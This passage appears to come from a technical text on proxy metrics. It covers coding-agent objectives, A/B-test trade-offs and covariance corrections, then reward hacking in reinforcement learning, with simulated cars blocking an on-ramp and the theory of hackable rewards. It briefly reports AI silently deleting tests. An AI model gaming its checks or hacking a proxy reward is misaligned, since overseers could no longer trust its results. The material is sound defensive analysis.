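The experiment would need many changes because failures are uncommon. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 8,100 changes on each route. Pull requests at He's company averaged about 7,000 a month, so it could assign enough for two routes in under three months, though it would have to wait longer to see which changes failed. This design would miss harm that builds up across a whole program, such as code that nobody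 understands any more. To detect that harm, the company would have to assign whole teams or repositories, and it would need more data because changes by the same team resemble one another.

### Objectives for a coding agent

A company that deploys a coding agent has to choose the agent's objectives before anyone has run such an experiment. If it rewards the agent only for merged pull requests, quality becomes a hidden objective. The flat revert rate at He's company isn't a good reason to leave quality out, because people were still reviewing most of the changes, and nobody had told an optimiser to produce as many as possible regardless of quality.

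Adding the revert rate as a second objective would help only a little. An agent with 5 reverts among 100 changes could halve its rate by submitting another 100 trivial changes, without preventing any faults. The number and severity of failures would be harder to improve by adding trivial changes, provided that the company compares agents doing the same work. Completed features that people use would be a better measure of speed than lines of code or pull requests.

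Failures may take months to appear, but an agent needs feedback within minutes or days. Automated tests are quick, but Kim reports seeing AI silently delete tests, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests used to evaluate it. The company can also follow a sample of the agent's changes for a year and check whether those that scored well at first caused fewer failures later. If they didn't, the company should change the quick measure before giving the agent more freedom.

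Reviewers' time needs a separate limit. An agent that submits twice as many changes takes up attention that people would otherwise spend finding faults, and a count of merged changes doesn't measure that loss. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside the target for output. The agent could then raise its output only as fast as people could check its work, unless the company first showed that some kinds of change were safe without human review.

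## Clicks, retention and other metrics in online experiments

In an A/B test, a company gives a new feature to a random half of a group of users and compares the two halves to see whether the feature helps. A large website or app may run hundreds of these tests a year, each recording many metrics. One metric, called the north star, usually represents what the company ultimately wants, such as how many subscribers are still paying six months later. It is hard to judge a feature by the north star in a two-week test, because the metric responds slowly and most features hardly move it. Companies therefore judge most features by a faster proxy such as clicks, which is safe only if features that raise clicks don't tend to harm the north star.

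Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, cites an observation by Cunningham and Kim that good outcomes usually go together across users, while product changes often improve one at the expense of another. Click-bait is the standard example. Keen users click a lot and rarely cancel, so clicks and retention are correlated across users. But a sensational headline gets more clicks from the same people, who may then feel cheated and leave.

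### Testing one feature

Suppose a new style of headline raises clicks by 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 3%, and lowers the number of users who come back the next month by 0.4%, with an interval from 0.1% to 0.7%. Neither interval includes zero, so the experiment is good evidence that clicks and retention conflict in the choice between the old headlines and the new ones. If the interval for retention had run from a fall of 0.9% to a rise of 0.1%, the experiment would be good evidence only that clicks rose.

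Testing the two changes separately keeps false alarms rare. If the headlines don't trade retention for clicks, then either clicks didn't rise or retention didn't fall, and that metric has at most a 2.5% chance of showing a significant change in the direction that would suggest a trade-off. A single test on a combined measure, such as the gap between the two changes, doesn't give the same protection. If clicks rose by 2% and retention stayed the same, the gap would be clearly significant even though nothing had got worse.

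This protection holds for a pair of metrics that the company chose beforehand. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues report in *A Dirty Dozen* (2017) that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment. If a feature raises clicks and has no effect on 200 other metrics, about five of those will still seem to fall significantly by chance, and an analyst who searched through them could report five false trade-offs. The best remedy is to repeat the experiment. A feature in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once seemed to improve a key measure of user satisfaction (p = 0.029), but the team repeated the experiment with twice the traffic and found no significant change.

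The way a company defines a metric can also make objectives seem to trade off when they don't. On Microsoft's news site, MSN.com, a team moved a block of links higher up the page, and the share of views that led to a click fell by 40%. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but views rose by 200% because people no longer had to scroll down to see it, so the ratio fell to 1.74/3, or 0.58, of its earlier value. Revenue went up, and Dmitriev and colleagues judged the experiment a success. They recommend reporting the numerator and denominator of every ratio alongside the ratio itself.

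Averages can also hide a trade-off. Bing tested a new way of placing advertisements that raised revenue by 2.3% while showing 0.6% fewer advertisements per page, an apparent gain on both counts. But the fall came from pages that people reloaded with the back button. On the pages they saw first, which mattered more, the number of advertisements rose by 0.3%. The team had meant to keep that number the same and concluded that the experiment had failed to do so.

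### Guardrails and harm that a test can't see

A company can't treat hundreds of metrics as objectives, but it can pick a few to improve and a few to protect. Microsoft calls the second group guardrail metrics. Page load time is a typical example. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, so the company accepts small increases in load time, but it generally won't launch a feature that causes a large one.

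A small experiment may be unable to detect a fall that matters, so it is a mistake to launch just because a guardrail shows no statistically significant fall, as many teams do. In one MSN.com experiment, the number of pages each user viewed rose by 0.5%, which wasn't statistically significant, although a change that big would often be important for a site of that size. The confidence interval stretched about 5% in either direction, so the result was compatible with a serious loss. A change had to be at least 7.8% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

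A better method is to decide first how large a loss would be acceptable, then launch only if the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. For example, a company that will accept a loss of up to 0.5% in retention would launch only if the interval excluded losses greater than 0.5%.

| Feature | Estimated change in retention | 95% confidence interval | Significant fall? | Could the loss exceed 0.5%? |
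|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2% | −1.4% to +1.0% | No | Yes |
| B | −0.2% | −0.3% to −0.1% | Yes | No |

A team looking for significant falls in retention would launch A and reject B. It should instead launch B and either reject A or test it on more users. B does trade retention for whatever it improves, but the company has already said it can accept a loss of that size. The better method needs more users, since halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many, and this may be why teams avoid it.

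A guardrail also gives a team no reason to do better than the limit. If 20 features each slow a page by 0.5%, and each passes its own test, the page ends up about 10% slower. So a metric should be an objective if every loss matters. A guardrail suits a metric for which small losses don't matter, or one whose total loss the company also tracks across launches.

### Why effects can seem to agree across experiments

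A single experiment shows how one feature affected clicks and retention. To find out whether features that raise clicks generally lower retention, a company can compare the estimated effects on both metrics across all its past experiments. Random assignment makes each estimate unbiased, but the correlation between the estimates can still differ from the correlation between the true effects.

The estimated effect of a feature on clicks is x + e, where x is the true effect and e is an error that depends on which users happened to land in which group. Its estimated effect on retention is y + f. The errors e and f are related because they come from the same people. If the group with the new feature happens to contain more keen users, both clicks and retention will look better than they should. The errors are unrelated to the true effects, so across many experiments

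cov(x + e, y + f) = cov(x, y) + cov(e, f).

Suppose the true effects on clicks and retention have a variance of 2 each and a covariance of −1, and the errors have a variance of 4 each and a covariance of +2. The observed effects then have a variance of 6 each and a covariance of +1, so the observed correlation is about 0.17, while the true correlation is −0.5. The company would conclude that features which raise clicks tend to raise retention slightly, when they actually tend to lower it.

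Running larger experiments reduces the error, but running more experiments of the same size doesn't, because the observed covariance just converges on +1. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error term is 4/n times the covariance of the two metrics across users, where n is the number of users in each experiment. With twice as many users per experiment, the error term in the example falls to 1 and the observed covariance is zero. With four times as many, the error term falls to 0.5 and the observed covariance is −0.5, which at least has the right sign.

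The formula also shows where the false agreement comes from. If a company ran a hundred experiments in which both groups got the same product, every true effect would be zero. The estimated effects on clicks and retention would still be correlated, as strongly as clicks and retention are across users, because errors in the estimates reintroduce the correlation that randomisation was meant to remove.

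### Netflix's correction

Bibaut and colleagues, most of whom work at Netflix, propose several ways to remove the error term. One is a jackknife, a statistical method that repeats a calculation leaving out one observation at a time. It works like this:

1. Double every user's clicks and retention, and put a minus sign in front of the values for users who didn't get the feature. With two equal groups, the average of these new values is the estimated effect.
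2. For each user, calculate the effect on clicks from everyone else in the experiment, and multiply it by that user's own value for retention.
3. Average these products over all the users in the experiment, then over all the experiments.
4. Subtract the product of the average effect on clicks and the average effect on retention.

Step 2 leaves the user out to remove the error shared by the two estimated effects. The product of those effects is an average over every pair of users, with clicks taken from one and retention from the other. This includes self-pairs, in which a keen user's many clicks multiply that user's own high retention, which introduces the shared error. The errors of two different users are unrelated, so leaving out the self-pairs removes the error term on average.

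The jackknife needs data on every user in every experiment, and the researchers say it takes a lot of computation. They describe Netflix using a simpler method, which they call the total-covariance estimator, that subtracts the error term directly. In the example, it turns +1 into +1 − 2 = −1. Netflix can estimate the covariance of two metrics across users very precisely because it has so many users. But unlike the jackknife, this method assumes that the covariance across users is about the same in every experiment.

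The researchers tested the correction on 96 comparisons from Netflix experiments, using one short-term metric and one long-term metric. They shrank the experiments by randomly sampling their users. With a million users per experiment, the line relating effects on the two metrics was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. The correction typically removed about 63% of the bias in the covariance. However, they measured that bias against the corrected covariance from the full experiments, which they took as the truth. The test therefore shows that the correction brings estimates from small experiments closer to those from large ones, but it can't show that the estimates from the large ones are right.

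Netflix uses these corrected covariances to build proxies and to weigh metrics against each other when a feature improves one and worsens another. In the example, the covariance of −1 divided by the variance of 2 gives a slope of −0.5, so a feature that raises clicks by one unit is expected to lower retention by half a unit. This prediction applies to features like those already tested, and it doesn't mean that the clicks themselves cause the drop. Bibaut and colleagues show that the slope measures the effect of the short-term metric only if the features' other effects on the long-term metric are unrelated to their effects on the short-term one. Click-bait probably breaks that condition, because the exaggeration that attracts clicks also damages trust.

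### When correcting makes the choice worse

Provenzano, who works at the online fashion retailer Zalando, accepts that the correction estimates the true covariance better. But a company choosing a proxy wants to know which candidate is best, and better individual estimates can produce a worse ranking.

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and A is the better one.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap |
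|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance with the north star | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shared error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A ranks first on both the true and the observed covariances. But the company has to estimate the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments, so its figures are uncertain. It can estimate the shared error almost perfectly, because it has data from millions of customers. Subtracting that error shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but barely reduces the uncertainty. If chance variation in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.4, the company will rank A first about 98% of the time without the correction and only about 69% of the time with it. It would need 16 times as many experiments to do as well with the correction.

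The example works because the better candidate also has the larger shared error. If B were the click-bait metric, with a shared error of 1.5, the observed covariance would be 2.0 for A and 2.3 for B. A company that left the error in would then rank B first, and running more experiments would only make it more confident in that wrong ranking. So the argument depends on whether better proxies tend to have larger shared errors, and Cunningham and Kim's observation gives a reason to expect that they don't.

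Provenzano checked this with 262 experiments from one consumer platform, using 69 candidate proxies and short-term profit as the north star metric. He split the customers in each experiment into random halves, measured the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on profit in the other, and compared the two effects across experiments. Because the halves contain different people, they have no error in common. The candidates' ranking by this measure correlated at 0.65 with their ranking by shared error. On this platform, then, proxies that were closely related to profit across customers also tended to have effects that followed the effects on profit across experiments.

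That figure is less reliable than it looks, because 55 of the 69 candidates are combinations of the other 14. For those 14 metrics alone, the correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

To measure how much the correction would harm the ranking of candidates, he simulated experiments like the real ones, in which he knew the true ranking. The uncorrected correlation put 82% of pairs of candidates in the right order, compared with 73% for the slope from Netflix's total-covariance method and 64% for a stricter correction. A mild correction that allowed for noise in the proxy but left the shared error alone did best, at 85%. He gave every method the exact size of the error, so the lower scores didn't come from estimating it badly. When he removed the shared error from the simulated data, the uncorrected method fell to 60% and Netflix's slope stayed at about 72%. The correction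 therefore helps when the error contains no useful information.

The real experiments showed the same pattern. Provenzano ranked the proxies on half of them and used the other half to estimate how much profit decisions based on each proxy would have brought. The correlation between ranking and profit was 0.25 without correction, 0.21 with Netflix's slope and about 0.12 with the stricter corrections. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Ranking the proxies by the shared error alone, which is in effect their relationship with profit across customers, gave the highest correlation, about 0.30. This is surprising, given how badly such relationships can mislead. But the result is only about ranking proxies on one platform, and doesn't show that raising a proxy with a high correlation would raise profit.

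Correction pays when the company has more experiments or measures its north star better. On this platform, only about 10% of the variation in the measured effects on profit was real, and the rest was noise. In the main simulation, the number of experiments at which Netflix's slope first ranked proxies better than no correction depended heavily on that share:

| Real share of the variation in north-star effects | Smallest number of experiments tried at which correction won |
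|---|---|
| 10% | None, up to 1,000 |
| 37% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 262 |
| 95% | 50 |

The correction did less well in a second version of the simulation, which estimated the true relationships differently. There it gave better results only when the share was 95% and there were at least 100 experiments. The published collections whose size Provenzano could confirm contain between 123 and 307 experiments.

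A collection of experiments can also be less informative than its size suggests. A few large effects dominated the comparison on this platform, so for a typical candidate the 262 experiments were equivalent to only about ten equally influential ones. Provenzano advises companies to calculate this effective number, run the split-half check on their own data, and test any ranking on experiments they didn't use to produce it.

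Netflix's correction and Provenzano's objection to it are compatible because they apply to different decisions. A company that wants to know whether clicks and retention conflict needs the sign of the true covariance, and in the example with −1 and +2 it can't get that without accounting for the error. If the company has already decided to use one of 69 proxies and wants the best one, an error that raises every score matters only if it changes how the proxies rank. Even for the first decision, a correction needs plenty of data. In the simulations with 262 experiments, one correction removed nearly all the bias from the estimated correlations, but the corrected estimates were still further from the true values, on average, than the uncorrected ones.

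### How much the weights matter

A company that knows how its features' true effects on two metrics are related can work out how much it would lose by choosing the wrong balance between them. *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) recommends drawing an ellipse.

Take 100 possible features, each with some effect on metric X and some effect on metric Y. The effects average zero, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of ρ. The company gives X a weight of 1 and Y a weight of w, and launches every feature whose weighted total is positive. If the effect of each feature doesn't depend on which others the company launches, the total changes it can expect are

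X = 39.9(1 + wρ)/√(1 + w² + 2wρ)

Y = 39.9(w + ρ)/√(1 + w² + 2wρ).

The number 39.9 is 100 times the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. Whatever the value of w, these totals satisfy

X² − 2ρXY + Y² = 39.9²(1 − ρ²),

which is the equation of an ellipse. It has the same shape as the cloud of points that the features make on a graph of X against Y. The Pareto front is the part of the ellipse between the point where X is highest and the point where Y is highest.

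| Correlation of true effects | Total change in X and Y, choosing by X alone | Total change in X and Y, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 39.9, 31.9 | 37.8, 37.8 |
| 0 | 39.9, 0 | 28.2, 28.2 |
| −0.5 | 39.9, −19.9 | 19.9, 19.9 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the metrics still conflict, because moving from the first policy to the second gives up about 2 units of X for about 6 of Y. But a company that ignored Y would get most of the available improvement in it anyway. Cunningham calls this a tight trade-off. With a correlation of −0.5, ignoring Y does real damage, and he calls the trade-off loose. So a strong positive correlation between true treatment effects doesn't rule out a conflict, but it does limit how much is lost by ignoring one of the metrics, which a correlation across users doesn't do.

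This depends on having the right correlation. In the earlier example, the true correlation was −0.5 and the observed one was 0.17. A company that drew its ellipse from the observed effects would expect to gain some retention by launching features for their clicks, but would lose some. Cunningham's simulations with several other distributions gave roughly egg-shaped fronts, but the ellipse describes only features like the ones already tested, and no formula can account for features that raise clicks in ways nobody has tried.

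The trade-off also depends on who is choosing. Suppose one team's features mostly affect X and another's mostly affect Y. Each team may face a tight trade-off, since changing the weights hardly changes which of its own features it launches. The company can move staff between the teams, so it faces a loose trade-off between the same two metrics. Cunningham argues for this with diagrams and says he hasn't derived a formula for the combined front, but the reasoning seems sound. The company has options that neither team has, so experiments within a team can't measure what the company gives up by favouring one metric.

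### Choosing a proxy and deciding how far to trust it

A good proxy has to respond quickly to features and agree with the north star. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) examined 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, where the north star was the number of daily users. It measured each metric's sensitivity, meaning the share of experiments in which the metric changed significantly, and the correlation between short-term effects on the metric and long-term effects on the north star. More sensitive metrics tended to have lower correlations. The short-term value of the north star was the least sensitive metric and agreed best with its long-term value.

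A mixture of metrics might do better than any single one, so a list of existing metrics can't show that sensitivity and correlation must trade off. The researchers therefore searched for proxies that were weighted averages of up to 15 metrics. They divided the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and looked for the weights that gave the highest correlation within each band. The results form a Pareto front, on which sensitivity increases only when correlation falls.

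They then used one of these proxies in more than 500 later experiments, where it changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy also did so 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction in these cases, though in other analyses they saw it move the wrong way in fewer than 1% of experiments.

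These results are good, but they are most convincing for features with large effects, because only those move the long-term north star enough to check the direction. Zito and colleagues also acknowledge that noise in the north star makes it hard to tell whether a proxy agrees with it because their effects are related or because their errors are. Their correlations don't correct for shared error. Judging by Provenzano's evidence, this may do little harm to the choice of proxy, but it probably makes every proxy on the front look more closely correlated with the north star than it is.

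To avoid much of this problem, they recommend keeping a group of users who get none of the features launched based on the proxy, then comparing their north star metric with everyone else's after a long period. Small effects add up over many launches, so this comparison can detect changes that no single experiment could. It would also detect a 10% slowdown in a page that had built up in steps of 0.5%.

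A company that can measure the north star during an experiment, even badly, doesn't have to choose between it and the proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes to decide by a weighted average of the two estimated effects. For reasonably large experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) · 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

In this formula, Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the proxy and the north star, and Γ is its north-star column. Ω is the covariance matrix of the two metrics across users, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for statistical significance. The middle term penalises noisy metrics. As n grows, it shrinks towards zero, leaving Σ⁻¹Γ, which puts all the weight on the north star because Γ is a column of Σ. In a small experiment the penalty is large, and most of the weight usually goes to the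 proxy, which is less noisy.

Chou applied this to 15 Netflix experiments with 50 versions of the product, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star metric. Clicks changed significantly in about 60% of the versions and plays in about 25%. With fewer than about 2 million users in each group, the formula put all the weight on clicks. The weight on clicks fell to 52% at 5 million users, the typical size, and to about 10% at 25 million. These percentages depend on the units of each metric, so 52% doesn't mean that clicks determined half of each decision. Chou calculated from the fitted model that blending the metrics would bring more plays than using either alone, once experiments are large enough for plays to get some weight. Chou didn't compare the rules in new experiments.

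He also checked for shared error by splitting the users in each experiment, much as Provenzano did. The relationship between the effects on clicks and plays hardly changed, so shared error seems to have mattered little in these very large experiments.

Simulations in the same paper show why it matters to keep the north star in the decision. Chou counted how often each rule would launch features with no effect on the north star. With the proxy alone, these launches became more common as experiments got larger, unless the two metrics agreed perfectly, because a large experiment reliably detects a small improvement in the proxy whether or not the north star also improves. With the blend, they became rarer as experiments got larger.

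But a blend is still an average, so a company that uses one can accept a trade-off without noticing. Suppose a feature raises clicks by 1 unit and lowers plays by 0.5. With weights of 52% on clicks and 48% on plays, its score is 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28, and the company will launch it if that is significant. In an experiment with a million users in each group, the fall in plays wouldn't count at all. The company should also test plays separately and set a limit on how far they may fall, particularly if its teams have started designing features to get clicks.

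## A proxy reward that tracks the true one until it is optimised

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a higher score, called the reward. What the designers care about is often hard to express as a formula, so they may use a proxy, as when an online platform uses clicks in place of retention. Reward hacking happens when the program learns to earn a high proxy reward while doing badly on the true one.

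Simulations are useful for studying this because researchers can write down both the true reward and the proxy, then train the program on the proxy alone. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) did this in *Correlated Proxies* with a simulated highway where cars join from an on-ramp.

### A car that stops on the ramp

Most of the simulated cars follow a standard model of how people drive, and the program controls a few others. The true reward is negative commute time, so shorter commutes score higher. The proxy is the average speed of all the cars. For comparison, the researchers trained a controller to imitate the model of human driving.

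Under the imitation controller, the two rewards are clearly positively correlated, because journeys are shorter when traffic moves faster. A designer who saw this might well tell the program to maximise average speed.

The program trained to maximise average speed learned to keep a car stopped on the ramp. The cars behind it couldn't merge, so traffic on the highway never had to slow down for them. Average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

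| Controller | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on speed, with a penalty for departing from human driving | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

These are medians over five training runs. By the true reward, maximising speed was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving. Speed and commute time therefore conflict across these controllers, but it was probably possible to improve on the imitation controller in both. The program with the penalty had much shorter journeys than the imitation controller, and presumably a higher average speed too, since speed was all it could gain by departing from human driving.

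### Policies that two rewards rank differently

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, or situation, the program can be in. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one may choose at random. A policy's expected reward is the average it would earn over many runs, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Expected reward depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. If 30% of a policy's actions earn a reward of 2 and 70% earn a reward of 1, its expected reward is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3.

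Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a change of policy could raise one reward and lower another. They call two rewards hackable over a set of policies if it contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected rewards. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. In the terms used for engineering designs, hackable rewards conflict and unhackable ones are in harmony, with policies as the options.

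Two rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons if either is trivial or if they are equivalent. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same amount of it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other pairs are unhackable over the set of all stationary policies, which are those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The theorem's only assumptions about the environment are that it has finitely many states and actions and that the program can reach every state.

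The result also holds for any smaller set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are only slightly different. The set of policies that come close to the highest possible reward contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies, so a designer can't avoid the theorem by considering only the policies in one of these sets.

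### Why mixing creates a conflict

Suppose a program makes a single choice between three actions, a, b and c.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 0 |
| Always b | 1 | 0.2 |
| Always c | 2 | 2 |
| a 60% of the time, c 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both rewards rank the three actions in the same order, so Kendall's coefficient is 1. But moving from b to the mixture raises the proxy from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.8, so the rewards are hackable.

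Any mixture of a and c that picks c between 10% and 50% of the time would also show the conflict, because b is halfway from a to c on the true reward but only a tenth of the way on the proxy. This range disappears only if b is equally far along on both, as it would be if the proxy gave a, b and c rewards of 0, 5 and 10. The proxy would then be five times the true reward, and so equivalent to it.

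The argument is less simple when a program makes many decisions in a row, because tossing a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right" is different from tossing it at every step, and only the second is a stationary policy. The theorem relies instead on each expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If a policy takes every action at least occasionally, small changes to it can shift those frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Each reward rises fastest in one direction, and unless that direction is the same for both, some change raises one reward and lowers the other.

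### Smaller sets of policies

Unhackable proxies are easier to find for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. In the example, a proxy that assigns the actions rewards of 0, 0 and 2 is unhackable over the three deterministic policies without being equivalent to the true reward. It ranks a and b equally but never reverses the true reward's ordering of any pair.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy generally exists for finite sets of policies. They gradually alter the true reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies, and stop when the first pair becomes equal. The set does need enough variety. With only two policies, for example, any two non-trivial rewards must rank them either the same way or in opposite ways.

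A proxy that looks like a harmless simplification may still be hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over the deterministic policies, because leaving out the kitchen can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the opposite.

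Ignoring differences in value can be harmless too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the pair is worth only 2.5.

These guarantees no longer hold when policies can be random. With the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time gets a lower proxy reward, 0.5, but a higher true reward, 1.5. Since programs usually try actions at random while they learn, a guarantee about deterministic policies may apply to the finished program but not to the policies it follows during training.

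### Conflicts that do no harm

The three-action example is hackable, but an optimiser that maximises the proxy will always choose c, which is also best on the true reward. The Pareto front has a single point, and the two rewards conflict only over policies that the optimiser would abandon. Average speed and commute time are also hackable by this definition, and the result there was a disaster, so the definition doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

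Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Their example is a program learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. But they add that such policies matter if they are simple enough to appear early in training, since designers might come to trust the proxy before the true reward starts to fall.

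One remedy they suggest is to ignore a conflict unless the true reward falls by more than some tolerance. In the three-action example, moving from b to a mixture of 89% a and 11% c raises the proxy only from 0.2 to 0.22 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.22. Ignoring this harmless conflict would require a tolerance of nearly 0.8, which is large on a scale from 0 to 2. They also suggest weighting each conflict by how likely the optimiser is to encounter it. This seems more promising, but it requires predicting what the optimiser will do.

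Hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem is best read as ruling out a general guarantee. A designer who wants safety has to limit which policies the program can adopt, limit how hard it optimises, or check the finished policy before using it.

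### Correlation relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the observation that people choose a proxy because it seems to track the true reward in ordinary behaviour. They therefore define a proxy relative to a reference policy, which they call the base policy. In the traffic case, this policy imitates human driving. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its Pearson correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that occur under the reference policy.

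Such a proxy is hackable, in their sense, if some policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, the traffic proxy is hackable and the three-action proxy is safe. The definition also excludes any reward that was never a sensible proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

They then prove a lower bound on the true reward of any new policy:

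(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. If something happens a fraction q of the time under the reference policy and p under the new one, it contributes (p − q)²/q to χ², so a large increase in something rare adds a lot to χ².

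The proof takes three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them T (true) and P (proxy).
2. Under the reference policy, P − rT has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². This is the part of the bound that concerns the proxy's error.
3. Changing how often things happen can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Under the new policy, the average of P − rT is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

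A simplified version of the traffic problem illustrates the effect of the bound. Suppose that under ordinary driving the road is jammed 49% of the time, flowing 49% of the time, and flowing with the ramp blocked 2% of the time. The proxy gives these situations −1, 1 and 2, and the true reward gives them −1, 1 and −3. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.78. Suppose also that the program can choose how often each situation occurs.

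| Jammed, flowing, blocked | χ² | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Actual gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 0%, 93%, 7% | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 49 | 1.91 | −3.18 | −2.73 |

The gains are in standard deviations. The last row shows the result of maximising the proxy alone. The middle row shows the result of maximising the proxy minus a penalty of σ′√((1 − r²)χ²), which is the same as maximising the guarantee. With the penalty, the program still blocks the ramp more than ordinary drivers do, because the proxy rewards blocking, but the true reward improves overall.

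If ordinary drivers blocked the ramp only 0.1% of the time, with the remaining time split equally between the other two situations, the correlation would rise to 0.99, but blocking the ramp permanently would be just as bad as before. When the harmful behaviour is rarer, the proxy correlates better with the true reward, and the program has to depart further from ordinary driving to reach that behaviour. A correlation alone therefore can't show that a proxy is safe, so the bound also needs a measure of distance from ordinary driving.

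### How to measure the distance

Designers of language models commonly use a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the logarithm of how much more common something becomes. If a ramp goes from being blocked 2% of the time to always being blocked, the KL divergence is about 3.9 and χ² is 49. If the ramp had originally been blocked only 0.1% of the time, they would be 6.9 and 999. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that χ² is therefore better at keeping a program away from behaviour it has hardly any data about.

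They also argue that the penalty should depend on which states the program reaches, not only on which actions it chooses. In another of their simulations, the program controls the insulin of a patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions, but it can eventually take the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

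In that simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand, and the program trained on the proxy without a penalty had −599. The best penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference policy, while the best penalty on states and actions gave −47.6. The choice of penalty mattered less in traffic, where the best penalty on actions gave −1.29 and the best on states and actions gave −1.15.

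The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths, which can be expressed as multiples of the proxy's standard deviation under ordinary driving. These are some of the results in traffic, using χ² on states and actions:

| Strength of penalty | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 |
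| 0.5 | −1.38 |
| 1 | −1.85 |

Ordinary driving scored −2.28. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the median was good, but the runs varied so much that at least one of the five must have gone badly wrong. A designer who is unsure should choose a stronger penalty, because too strong a penalty lost some of the improvement, while one that was too weak led to reward hacking.

The researchers could find the best strength only because they knew the true reward. Someone who didn't know it could use the theoretical value, √(1 − r²), which is 0.44 when the correlation r is 0.9. In traffic, any correlation up to about 0.98 would have given a strength in the range that beat ordinary driving. But the designer has to estimate r, which means measuring the true reward at least for ordinary behaviour.

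The guarantee can also be useless. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy is guaranteed a gain above zero. The guarantee also covers only policies that stick to things the reference policy sometimes does. If no ordinary driver had ever blocked the ramp, we couldn't learn from the data how bad that is, however strong the correlation.

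### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that patterns in past data usually break down when someone relies on them to control events. People now use "Goodhart's law" for many kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and a correlation measured beforehand gives good warning of only one of them.

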